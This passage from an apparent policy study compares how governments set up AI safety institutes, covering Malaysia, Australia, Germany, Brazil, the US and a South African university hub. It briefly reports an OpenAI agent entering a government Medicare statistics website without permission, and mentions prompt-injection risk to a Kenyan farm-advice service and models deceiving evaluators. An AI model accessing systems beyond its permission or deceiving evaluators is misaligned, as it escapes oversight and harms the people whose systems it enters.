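In September 2025 the University of Cape Town opened the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. iAfrica reported that the hub is part of AI for Development, a programme that Britain and Canada fund, and that Britain announced the hub with other projects for Africa. The hub is due to publish research, build tools that detect risks in several African languages, and train students and policymakers over three years. Neither iAfrica nor ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) gives its budget. The British announcement also included £2.75 million for a separate project that measures whether AI tools improve people's lives.

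A British and a Canadian official spoke at the opening. Emily Middleton, from the ministry that runs the British institute, argued that people in African countries are the most exposed to AI risks but have little influence over how companies build the systems. The university's vice-chancellor, Mosa Moshabela, wanted Africa to secure its future in AI "on its own terms". That will be harder if the hub depends on foreign grants after the first three years.

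The hub does some of the work of an AI safety institute, but the South African state did not create it. It might become a national institute or make one seem unnecessary. Britain and Canada can set up a university hub much more quickly than a foreign government can approve, staff and fund an institute.

The same programme paid for the proposal for a continental institute, according to the reference list in Iluobe and Selvan's essay. One of the proposal's authors works for the Canadian funder, the International Development Research Centre. Seven, including the lead author, work at the Global Center on AI Governance, the university's partner in the hub, and another, Jonathan Shock, is interim director of the university's AI initiative. So the best-known African call for an institute came from a small group of specialists with British and Canadian support. That may explain why the idea has spread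 widely among researchers but hardly at all among finance ministers. Segun and colleagues themselves observe that diaspora experts, universities and civil society do much of the work on AI safety in Africa. The group centred its plan on human rights, sovereignty and African languages, which differ considerably from the British institute's priorities, so the foreign support does not make it a foreign idea.

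Advocates have also asked rich countries to do more. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, youth activists from the campaign group Encode Justice, including its Kenyan, Ghanaian and Nigerian branches, published *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues). The paper called for the Global North to help establish AI safety institutes in the South, with a feasibility study within six months, detailed plans and funding proposals within a year, and the first groundwork within two years. It also proposed fellowships, joint emergency procedures and versions of the northern institutes' safety methods adapted to local conditions.

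They appealed partly to the North's own interest. They argued that companies could move risky AI to countries with weak rules, much as rich countries once shipped toxic waste to poor ones, and that governments might ignore international rules they had no part in writing. They deliberately did not address what southern governments should do. That is a weakness in practice, because a donor can pay for a feasibility study but cannot make a cabinet want the institute. With the two years almost over, no African government has announced an institute.

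No organisation has promoted these institutes to governments the way UNESCO promoted science councils. UNESCO had one clear message and advised its own member governments. The advocates of African safety institutes have grants, conferences and good connections, but they mostly talk to other specialists. Their British and Canadian sponsors have paid for university work instead of asking governments to build anything.

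### Do the tests measure the right harms?

Some African experts doubt that the usual kind of institute would help much. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it and on whom. Safety institutes mostly look for model risks, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to deceive evaluators. She fears deployment risks, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans or a welfare system that gives people no way to appeal. She cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel on AI that machines have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a mistake a model could make in a rural clinic even after passing every frontier test in London.

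Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Latin American government that used a model to find children at risk. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked them. But only about 3 in 1,000 children had the outcome it predicted, entry into a protection programme that separated them from their families. A model can score well by ranking the many children who were never in danger near the bottom. At its alert threshold, the model caught 73% of the real cases. Out of 1,000 children, it would flag about 50, including two of the three who were later separated. The model also rated 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of its training.

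They found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of working AI systems in the Global South over ten years, and no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa. They think the new safety institutes will not fill this gap, because governments designed them to examine frontier models, not to monitor systems already in use.

This is a fair description of the British institute, but it leaves out the company guides, multilingual tests and bias research of Japan, Singapore and India. Governments can evidently give an AI safety institute other tasks and keep the name. The criticism gives African governments a good reason not to copy Britain closely, but it does not explain why they have no institute at all. Orembo herself wants a regional institute under the African Union that would produce evidence from African settings. She also thinks that countries outside the Network lose a chance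 to influence what its members test.

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) replies to a different objection, that safety slows development. It argues that people adopt a technology when they trust it, and that investors prefer predictable rules. Its best example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users and helped it spread across the economy. It also cites the Philippines' Bataan nuclear plant, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power, as a warning against importing technology without attention to local risks.

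M-PESA supports the general point about trust but is little evidence about institutes, since Kenyans came to trust it without a state body that tested frontier technology. Wiaterek and colleagues write that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of their GDP in 2021, or $4.12 billion, but this looks wrong, because it would make the whole continent's GDP about $41 billion, less than Kenya's alone. Their case for protecting public systems does not depend on that figure, since they also cite a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica that cost an estimated 2.4% of the country's GDP. But preventing such attacks is mainly work for cybersecurity agencies, which many African countries already have.

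The reply is strongest where it agrees with Orembo's criticism that AI needs to be tested in the places where people use it. Eticas has done some of this testing in Kenya, so far with funding from Germany's development agency. Four of the thirteen AI projects it assessed in Africa and Asia between 2022 and 2026 were at least partly Kenyan, including a service that advises small farmers in Kenya and India. The service's developers had checked its answers carefully, but they had no organised defence against users who manipulate the system with hidden instructions, and no plan for incidents involving AI. It was also unclear who would be responsible if bad advice ruined a harvest. A Kenyan institute could do this kind of assessment without access to unreleased models.

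## Malaysia: an institute launched with a national AI plan

On 28 July 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, launched the Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) together with a five-year AI action plan and a national AI company, AI Malaysia Berhad. The nearest global AI summit, in New Delhi, had taken place five months earlier. Kenya's government, by contrast, published a national AI strategy that did not include an institute among its priorities.

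The company's opening seems to have determined the launch date. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo had announced the opening about a month in advance, when he spoke about standards, governance and training. Lowyat.net's report of his remarks, *Gobind*, does not mention the institute.

### A unit inside a company

Official descriptions of the institute differ. AI Malaysia's FAQ lists it as the last of the company's six functions. In the digital ministry's launch statement, the company itself takes on the role of national AI security institute. Gobind later told parliament that his ministry had set up the institute together with the company, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *马国拟明年初提呈AI法案 砂推介首款自研AI晶片* (2026). MY-AISafe is most likely a unit of the company, and "security institute" is probably another name for the same role, but only a founding document would confirm this.

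AI Malaysia replaced the National AI Office (NAIO), which the government had opened in December 2024 to coordinate AI policy. The company's main job is to carry out the national AI action plan, whose targets are almost all about growth. AI Malaysia's fact sheet, *National AI Action Plan 2026*, lists 28 initiatives, 300,000 to 500,000 new jobs and an extra 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of economic growth a year. The British institute also belongs to a ministry that wants people to use more AI, but Malaysia's testers work inside the organisation responsible for getting AI adopted. If they found a serious fault in a system that the company was promoting to hospitals, their employer would have a reason to play it down.

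The government could have given much of the institute's work to the company's separate function for "AI governance, trust and assurance" instead of creating a new institute. The separate title adds a name that foreign governments recognise, which suggests that Malaysia was partly imitating other countries when it chose this form.

### Little money and no law yet

In the 2027 budget, Anwar gave AI Malaysia nearly RM15 million (about $3.6 million), according to The Rakyat Post's *Budget 2027* (2026). He linked the money to a safe and ethical AI ecosystem and a target of 200,000 workers with AI skills. The year before, NAIO was due to get nearly RM20 million, according to The Star's *Anwar* (2025). The company has a wider mandate than NAIO, the office it replaced, but about a quarter less money unless it has other income.

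There is no public figure for the institute's funding alone. An equal sixth of the company's grant would be RM2.5 million (roughly $600,000) a year, close to the yearly average that India planned for its whole safety programme, but the real share could be much higher or lower. AI Malaysia's official description does not give a staff number either.

The institute has no statute of its own, but the government is preparing a law that could change its position. On 10 July, 18 days before the launch, NAIO published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the bill would create a Central AI Authority to maintain a risk framework, supervise assessments, support testing, set up incident reporting and cooperate with technical bodies abroad. These duties are nearly the same as the institute's. The authority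 would also investigate incidents and, according to the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), could issue directions and impose mandatory requirements.

The government could make the institute part of this authority. Malaysia's testers, unlike Britain's, would then work beside enforcement officers. It could instead keep the institute as an outside adviser, or end up with two bodies doing similar work. The lawyers expected the bill to reach parliament in 2026, but in October Gobind said early 2027.

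The bill is also the best evidence of a domestic need for the institute. It would ban AI systems built or used with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without that intent would count as high-risk, and the companies behind them would have to assess, document and monitor the risks. Companies would also have to report incidents, including near misses. Someone in government would have to be able to judge whether the risk assessments are sound. The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) shows that Anwar was discussing risks and incident reporting under the bill in February 2026, so this need was on record five months before the launch.

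### Borrowed tasks and local ones

The table compares the institute's stated tasks with the common model that Araujo and colleagues describe and with Malaysia's own plan and bill. The tasks come from the ministry's launch statement, except for incident reporting, which Gobind added in October.

| Task | Place in the common model | Place in Malaysia's plan or bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessments | Central | The bill would require them for high-risk systems |
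| Testing and red teaming | Central | The proposed authority would support testing |
| Standards and risk management | Central | Part of the plan's work on digital trust |
| Training specialists | Minor | One of the plan's five pillars |
| Technology transfer | Absent | Serves the aim of making AI products in Malaysia |
| Help with compliance | Minor, since most institutes stay away from regulation | Prepares companies and regulators for the bill |
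| Incident reporting | Minor | The bill would make it compulsory |

Red teaming is the function most clearly borrowed from abroad, while technology transfer is the clearest local addition, because it makes sense only for a country that expects to learn from foreign institutes and companies. Assessments and standards could be either borrowed or local, so they are weak evidence of where the government got the idea.

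The institute seems intended mostly for ordinary uses of AI. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes it as a source of technical expertise to help regulators and organisations manage the risks of adopting AI, which is close to what Orembo wanted for Africa. Gobind sounded more worried about advanced systems in October, when he answered a question in parliament about worldwide calls to slow AI down. He said the government must have controls, testing and human oversight in place before it allows wider use of more capable and autonomous systems. He then pointed to the institute and listed its duties as safety benchmarks, risk assessments and incident reporting, according to a report by the state news agency Bernama, carried in Arabic by the Egyptian site El Balad.

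Anwar has stressed local values more than either of these aims. At the launch he warned that technology must not erode religion, culture and morality (Shorouk News, also relaying Bernama). In February he had said that Malaysia's approach might differ from Western practice by giving special attention to citizens' rights and ethics. So far this emphasis has hardly affected the institute's tasks, which would be normal in most countries. Safety tests in Malay would be better evidence of localisation. The material for them may soon exist, because the 2027 budget includes a plan for public bodies to share language data with the national language agency.

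The institute is only a few months old, so it can be judged by its design and stated purpose but not yet by its results. The OECD's list of Malaysian AI initiatives includes a standards portal run by AI Malaysia, a voluntary code of ethics and a guide for company boards, all from 2026, but not the institute.

### Competing to be the regional hub

The government wants Malaysia to become a regional hub for AI safety and governance. In late 2025 the National AI Office's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, a short draft for public comment, warned that other Southeast Asian countries were increasing investment, training and computing power. It said that without a new plan, Malaysia risked losing skilled workers and part of its share of foreign investment in AI. This concern largely fits Simmons and colleagues' definition of competition.

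But the draft does not include a safety institute. To meet the threat, it proposes a worldwide search for talent, special zones for AI businesses and an AI law. Competition therefore explains the plan much better than it explains the institute, which the government must have added, at least publicly, in the eight months after the consultation closed.

The timing also doesn't fit a direct response to a rival. Singapore's institute had existed for 26 months when Malaysia launched its own, and a government afraid of losing investors to Singapore would probably have moved sooner. The two countries also worked together. AI Singapore's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance Driving Contextual AI Innovation Amid Trade-offs and Opportunities* (2026) records a roundtable that the research programme organised with Malaysia's digital ministry on adapting AI to local conditions.

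Competition for reputation is a more plausible motive. AI Malaysia writes that the country wants recognition for trusted governance and practical use of AI "rather than competing solely on frontier AI research". Britain made a similar calculation in 2023, when leading in safety looked cheaper than building a rival to ChatGPT. Malaysia also wants to rise in an index of governments' readiness for AI. The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025) puts it 24th of 193 countries, and the final plan's targets are the top 20 by 2028 and the top 10 by 2030. An institute costing a few million ringgit would be a cheap way to improve that rank if the index's compilers give credit for safety bodies.

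### A regional network before a national institute

Malaysia offered to lead a network on AI safety well before it had an institute. In January 2025 the digital ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, endorsed a Malaysian project for an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Gobind's ministry then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members. The region's leaders adopted the declaration on the network in Kuala Lumpur that October, while Malaysia held the ASEAN chair (MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025)). The network is supposed to promote research, build skills and help governments adopt AI safely, with a permanent secretariat in Malaysia.

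Malaysia was persuading ASEAN to form a regional AI safety network, and ASEAN did not press it for an institute in the way UNESCO had pressed states to create science councils. But the project did create an expectation that Malaysia would have an institute, because a country that hosts the region's safety secretariat looks odd if it has no testers to send to the meetings. This may be why the government wanted a body with that particular name. It is a reasonable guess, which a cabinet paper making the connection would confirm. The secretariat was due to start work in early 2026, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*, but AI Malaysia's list of functions does not include it.

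The global model influenced the regional plan. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said the plan matched worldwide calls for an international network on AI safety (The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* (2025)). Malaysia is not among the ten members of the International Network, so a regional network also gave it a leading role it could not have there.

### Who asked for it

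The Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS Malaysia), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, recommended a Malaysian institute in December 2024, 19 months before the launch. It was one of four recommendations in ISIS Malaysia's *AI Governance white paper* (2024). Two months later, ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states’ ability to mitigate risks* (2025) discussed the ASEAN network together with the model of a state-backed safety institute. The government may have taken the advice, but the gap is long, and by the time of the launch anyone following the subject knew of the foreign examples.

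Other advocates were already close to the government. Yeoh and Tan (2025), in *Malaysia’s role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, argued for regional cooperation because governments elsewhere were turning from safety to acceleration. Bryan Yeoh worked at the government-hosted centre that ran the ASEAN feasibility study. The centre belongs to a network set up by the World Economic Forum. The Forum also helped to organise the summit in Kuala Lumpur where the ministry promoted the ASEAN plan. The group photograph published with the news in Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* includes Gobind and a Microsoft vice-president. A report on Southeast Asia from Brookings (2025), an American think tank, lists contributors from AI Safety Asia, a Singaporean university and a European safety group. DiMaggio and Powell would expect professional contacts like these to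 spread an idea, but none of this shows that a foreign partner asked for a Malaysian institute.

Foreign money is an even weaker explanation. The United States offered Malaysia $50 million in November 2026, almost four months after the institute's launch, and the money was for a government-controlled cloud computing system (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*).

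In January 2026 the government was responding to a scandal at home by restricting access to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, over harmful AI-generated content. Communications minister Fahmi Fadzil argued that vulnerable people suffer when governance falls behind technology (Free Malaysia Today's *New research body launched to boost tech governance* (2026)). This fits the public-trust motive, as does the institute's stated purpose in MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), which is to build public trust in AI. But the government didn't need an institute to restrict Grok, or to use an online safety law and an age limit for social media against related harms. The institute also belongs to a different ministry from Fahmi's.

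The bill and the wish for public trust probably explain why Malaysia wanted people who could assess AI systems. The foreign model and Malaysia's role in ASEAN better explain why it called them an AI safety institute when the company already had a governance function. The company's launch explains the date.

### Brazil's announcement

Brazil is another middle-income country with a reported plan, but the evidence is much thinner. Kore and Dhawan write that Brazil announced an institute for environmental applications of AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, and the Delhi study of institutes in the Global South also includes it. Both accounts are secondary, so the plan is best treated for now as a statement of intent. Without a Brazilian decree, budget line or job advertisement, it isn't safe to say which ministry made the promise, what reasons it gave or whether anyone has started work.

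If Kore and Dhawan's account is right, Brazil announced its institute to a foreign audience, while Malaysia included its own in a domestic programme. On timing alone, Brazil fits emulation better. The environmental theme suggests localisation, since Brazil was due to host the UN climate conference in Belém nine months later and had a clear interest in linking AI to the climate. The theme also raises doubt about whether the institute would work on safety, because a body could be very useful in tracking deforestation with AI without testing whether any AI system is safe. Brazil has since become a founding member of WAICO, the China-led organisation, which gives it a place in international AI talks whether or not the institute ever opens.

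## Australia and Germany: institutes created after the United States changed course

Australia moved to create its institute in November 2025 and Germany in June 2026, both after the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the name of its own. Malaysia launched its institute more than a year after that change. All three went ahead after American interest had faded, which suggests that American pressure was not the main reason for creating these institutes.

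### From safety to standards in Washington

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit, and placed it inside NIST. Companies liked the institute, and more than 200 organisations had joined its consortium by autumn 2024, according to CSIS. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had promised to work with it on tests. But no law established the institute, so a new administration could easily change it. In October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to pass such a law before the end of the year.

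The United States changed course on 3 June 2025, when Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CIO Dive reported that Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to regulate anyone, so his complaint probably reflects the administration's view of Biden's AI policy in general more than anything the institute had done.

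The centre kept much of the old work. It stayed within NIST and became the main government contact for AI companies that wanted testing or joint research, according to slides from NIST (2025). Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hostile influence through rival countries' AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

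Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the news that the institute would continue its core mission under a new name. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organise the companies' letter to Congress, so he had a reason to stress that the institute had survived. Carvao (2025), at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. The list of risks to test supports MacKenzie, but the centre's later silence about its research makes Carvao's reading more convincing.

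### A network with a new coordinator

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network in November 2024. The members announced the results of their first joint test and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST.

The Trump administration stayed in the Network. CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and shared its experience of automated tests. NIST now described its aims as including innovation, American values and countering "authoritarian influence". After the meeting, the members confirmed the Network's new name, which omits the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator (UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The Network's purpose also narrowed from the founders' goal of a common understanding of AI safety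 to the science of evaluation, which members can share even if they disagree about which risks matter.

New institutes became rarer before Washington changed course and remained so afterwards. Eight governments, counting the EU, took their first step in the seven months from November 2023 to May 2024. In the following year, only India, Brazil and China have clearly dated announcements, all made after Trump took office in January 2025. Australia, Germany and Malaysia acted in the 18 months from June 2025. The sharpest fall therefore came while the Biden administration was still promoting the idea. Many of the richest and keenest governments had already acted by then, which probably explains the fall better than a loss of American pressure does.

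### Australia's eighteen months

Australia joined the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the Network that November, but did not announce its institute until 25 November 2025. That day Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that Australia had committed in Seoul to an institute and was now delivering it (Ayres 2025, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*). The commitment was probably less definite than he made it sound. Pralle and colleagues describe the Seoul text as a promise to support the development of such institutes and the links between them, which need not mean that every signatory would create one.

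Campaigners in Australia had treated the statement as a firm promise. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (April 2025) argued that Australia was the only signatory that had not met its commitments, and that this was a bad time to let down partners such as Britain, South Korea and the EU. The first claim was wrong, since Germany had also signed and had no institute. But campaigners can use even a vague international statement to accuse their own government of breaking its word, as they did in Australia.

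The campaign for an Australian institute began before the Seoul summit. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) dates the first calls to 2023. In March 2025 Australian experts published an open letter asking for both an institute and an AI law. The Business Council of Australia and others in business also came to support an institute, according to Startup Daily. The national engineering academy's report recommending one came out only a week before the government's announcement (ATSE's *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025)), too late to have had much effect.

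The proposed law may help to explain both the delay and the eventual choice of an institute. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, had consulted on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. In March 2025 an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta complained to Trump about the Australian proposals. The Strategist later recommended an institute as a way to protect Australian interests without the political risks of a law. If American pressure affected the decision, it may have made an institute more attractive because it was less provocative than a law, but the complaint came from companies and there is no sign that ministers reasoned this way.

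Tim Ayres, Husic's successor, gave mostly domestic reasons for creating the institute. It would test and monitor AI models, advise on gaps in the law and help keep Australians safe. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) adds that it was meant to strengthen public confidence and help ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law, a task closer to regulation than anything the British institute does. The ministers mentioned earlier action against deepfake pornography and "nudify" apps, but no new incident that forced them to act.

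The date also fits a domestic timetable. The government was preparing a national AI plan for the end of the year and left the institute's funding to its mid-year budget update. The New Delhi summit was almost three months away. The Network's San Diego meeting was much closer, but the ministers did not connect their announcement to it. They also kept the word "safety" nine months after Britain had dropped it, although The Strategist had suggested "security". A government that was simply following Britain would probably have changed the name.

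The Australian institute's budget appears to be small. An unsigned article, *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2026), puts it at $29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year if the figure is in Australian dollars, as seems likely. The article's website is a poor source, so the figure needs to be confirmed in the budget papers. The article describes Conroy as a philosopher and former military officer, and says the institute is responsible both for risks inside AI models and for harm to the people who use them.

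Britain's influence continued after the decision. During a visit by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, the British and Australian governments signed a memorandum on closer cooperation between their institutes (Ayres and Charlton, in *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*).

An incident in 2026 then led to a proposal that would give the Australian institute a more important job. In June an OpenAI agent entered a government website for Medicare statistics without permission, and the company did not tell the authorities until September. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed a separate regulator that could fine AI companies, according to an Associated Press report carried in Arabic by Arab48 (2026). Developers of advanced models would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent safety evaluations, and the institute would supply the technical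 expertise. This could give Australian testers a legal right to access models, whereas British testers rely on developers' goodwill. The government had not said when the rules would begin or how large the fines would be.

### Germany's security decision

Germany took longer. It signed the Seoul texts in May 2024, lost its expected place in the Network, and decided on an institute more than two years later. The idea had supporters well before Mythos. KIRA, a German think tank on AI risks, had been pressing for an institute on the international model since March 2025, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobbying register, *AI Security Institute* (2025). A paper filed in the same register that year proposed a narrow body to spot AI trends early, advise on national security and research AI-enabled threats. In October 2025 another group of researchers proposed a broader one.

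Wählisch recalls that the debate widened in 2026, when Germans began to discuss whether attackers could use Anthropic's Mythos model against the country's financial system. Germany had no access to Mythos at first, while the British institute tested it in April. On 8 June, Germany's National Security Council approved a German institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chaired the meeting, which also covered the Middle East and laws on essential supplies in a crisis (DPA's *Germany to set up AI safety institute* (2026)). The council's role and the meeting's agenda suggest that the government saw the institute mainly as a matter of security.

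Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the next day that he wanted an institute modelled on the British one, where leading experts would quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government (DPA, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). The government also wanted closer cooperation with foreign institutes and common international standards. In August, interior minister Alexander Dobrindt said the institute would help Germany catch up internationally on AI.

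However, prestige does not seem to have mattered much to the launch. According to a dpa-AFX report carried by FinanzNachrichten, the institute opened without a photo session or ceremony. A government that had created it mainly for display would have been unlikely to skip both.

### Bitkom's copy and the government's version

The strongest call to imitate Britain came from the industry group Bitkom, which represents more than 2,300 digital companies, including nearly all the global ones. Its *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) argues that Germany should follow the British model as closely as possible. Bitkom wanted the institute to work like a technology start-up inside government, with a famous technical director, quick hiring and salaries above the public pay scale. It asked for at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, but wanted the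 government to release the money only as the institute recruited top experts.

Bitkom also wanted the institute to examine only cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation and loss of control, and to leave workers' rights, consumer protection, privacy and AI ethics to other agencies. It wanted the institute to have no power to regulate. These limits would keep the institute focused, but they would also suit companies that do not want another official body to examine how they treat workers and customers.

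Bitkom's paper is poor evidence of why the government acted, because Bitkom wrote that the government was already planning to meet its Seoul commitment and that the open questions concerned the institute's design. The same caution applies to other lobbyists. OpenAI, for example, registered its support for a German institute in August 2026, two months after the decision (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)).

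The government accepted parts of the British model, above all the lack of regulatory powers, but its first version differs significantly from Bitkom's. The federal cybersecurity office (BSI) handles attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency handles unintended failures, such as a medical system that misses a tumour on an X-ray. The government also wants the institute to assess AI's opportunities and pass security findings to business and civil society.

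Pralle and colleagues see a serious problem with using these two agencies, because both enforce laws. A developer that voluntarily shared information might fear that the Network Agency would use it to ask the European Commission to act against the developer under the EU's AI Act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute give the agencies only general findings about AI risks, without confidential details about particular developers. They also favour a state-owned limited company, which could pay staff more and carry money from one year to the next if parliament passed the necessary law. In July the government could not yet say what permanent legal form the institute would take.

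The table puts the two new institutes side by side.

| | Australia | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 25 November 2025 | 8 June 2026 |
| Nearest global summit | New Delhi, almost three months later | New Delhi, almost four months earlier |
| Main official reasons | Seoul commitment, public safety, confidence in AI | Risks of advanced models, advice to government, cooperation abroad |
| Early advocates | AI safety campaigners, from 2023 | KIRA, from March 2025 |
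| Money | Reported $29.9 million over four years | Proposals of €60 million to €75 million a year |
| Staff | First general manager appointed in 2026 | Initial core from two federal agencies |
| Powers | Advises regulators and helps check compliance | Not a regulator |

### Evidence that the British institute was useful

By June 2026 Germany had evidence that earlier adopters had lacked. The British institute's tests of Mythos showed that a government could build a team good enough to get early access and produce useful information, which was what Germany had been missing. The tests did not show that the institute had prevented an attack or made AI safer overall.

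Bitkom drew on this record, citing the British evaluation of Mythos when it warned that Germany was badly prepared. It also pointed to the institute's conference papers, a study in the journal *Science*, and the other British ministries that now ask the institute for advice. It argued that good research persuades developers to share unreleased models because they benefit from the testers' skill. This is a reasoned case for learning from Britain, although Bitkom said little about the British approach's failures. Washington's role in Britain's later loss of access also suggests that skill is not always enough to secure access.

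Wildberger's reported remarks are weaker evidence. He named the British institute as the model and Mythos as the kind of system to test, but he did not cite a British finding or explain why the British design was better than a larger team at the BSI, which had already done some of this work. His aims matched the British success so closely that he had probably noticed it. A briefing paper to the National Security Council that discussed the British results would settle the matter.

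Some of the German debate sounds like emulation or competition. The day after the decision, Bitkom said that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France, and Dobrindt expressed a similar wish to catch up. Neither remark depends on what the foreign institutes had achieved. The order of events points more towards learning, because the government had seen foreign examples for two years and acted only after one of them had done something Germany could not. However, the government also gained a new reason to be afraid during the same two months.

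The case that Australia learned from British findings is weaker. Its ministers acted five months before the Mythos tests and cited the Seoul commitment and work with the Network. They could have cited earlier British research, but apparently did not. Information Age reported that Australia would "follow in the footsteps" of other major economies, but this was the magazine's description, not an official reason. A promise among allies, which campaigners at home pressed the government to keep, explains the Australian institute better than British evidence does.

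### More capable models as a common cause

Both governments, and Malaysia's, may simply have been reacting to better AI and to their dependence on the countries that make it. The Mythos announcement was a shock to all three, much as the release of ChatGPT had been. In Germany, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), a lobbying entry by the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, called for an institute to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks. In a paper in the German lobbying register, the association complained that Europe had neither access to the models nor a reliable picture of their abilities.

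This explains the German government's urgency well, but not Australia's decision, which came before Mythos, or Germany's choice of an institute. The EU's cybersecurity agency was due to receive access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report that The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* relays but could not confirm. Germany could have sought the same arrangement for the BSI instead of creating an institute. It seems likely that Mythos made the government act and that the British example influenced what it created.

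The British tests may have affected Washington too. In 2026 The Indian Express reported that the Trump administration was considering vetting AI models under rules that had some similarities to the British approach. The influence of the tests is again hard to separate from that of Mythos itself, since the American government had reason to worry about such a model without any advice from Britain.

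Dependence on foreign suppliers became more obvious in June 2026. The Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests, we must invest* complains that Australian researchers and companies lost access to the most advanced models that month, when the United States restricted the models to its own nationals. A parliamentary motion by the German Greens (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen), *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, also raised the June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. An institute that tests foreign models cannot replace one that its supplier withdraws, and neither group concluded that its country mainly needed testers. The Academy wanted more research money, computing power and Australian models, while the Greens called for European digital sovereignty.

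The American retreat could also have increased the demand for institutes. The Strategist argued in April 2025 that deregulation in the United States made developers less likely to address serious risks themselves, so Australia had to build its own expertise. That would be outside influence without pressure to create an institute, because the government would be responding to the loss of a stronger partner it could rely on. Australian ministers did not make this argument in public, but even if they believed it, criticising Washington would have been unwise.

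### What poorer countries can take from this

Australia and Germany show that governments can still want an institute after the United States has lost enthusiasm. Neither needed American money or training, so they don't show how a government that depends on American aid would have reacted. Both also had experienced agencies at home and close contact with the British institute. Konstantin Sietzy, one of the British institute's deputy directors, discussed building the German institute on a panel in Berlin that September with senior officials from the BSI and the Network Agency (AI & Data Summit's *Building a German AI Security Institute* (2026)). Kenya or Zambia could learn the same lessons from the Mythos tests but be unable to hire the people to act on them.

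The budgets differ just as much. The proposals for Germany would cost more than 20 times as much in a single year as India planned to spend on its whole safety programme over five years. Australia's reported budget is closer to what a middle-income country could afford, and its combination of model testing and advice on everyday harm may be more useful to such a country than Bitkom's copy of the British institute.

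Australia took 18 months to decide and Germany took two years, although both are rich and had specialists, campaigners and a public commitment. India and Kenya are poorer, so India's slow progress and Kenya's lack of an institute are not good evidence that their leaders do not care about AI safety.

Like Germany, Italy signed the Seoul texts, did not get a place in the Network and faced the same new models. In June 2026 it was not on Bitkom's list of countries that had built an institute. Italy's wealth, its signing of the texts and the arrival of the new models were evidently not enough to lead it to build one. Explaining why would require searching Italian lobbying records and cabinet decisions, as can be done for Germany.
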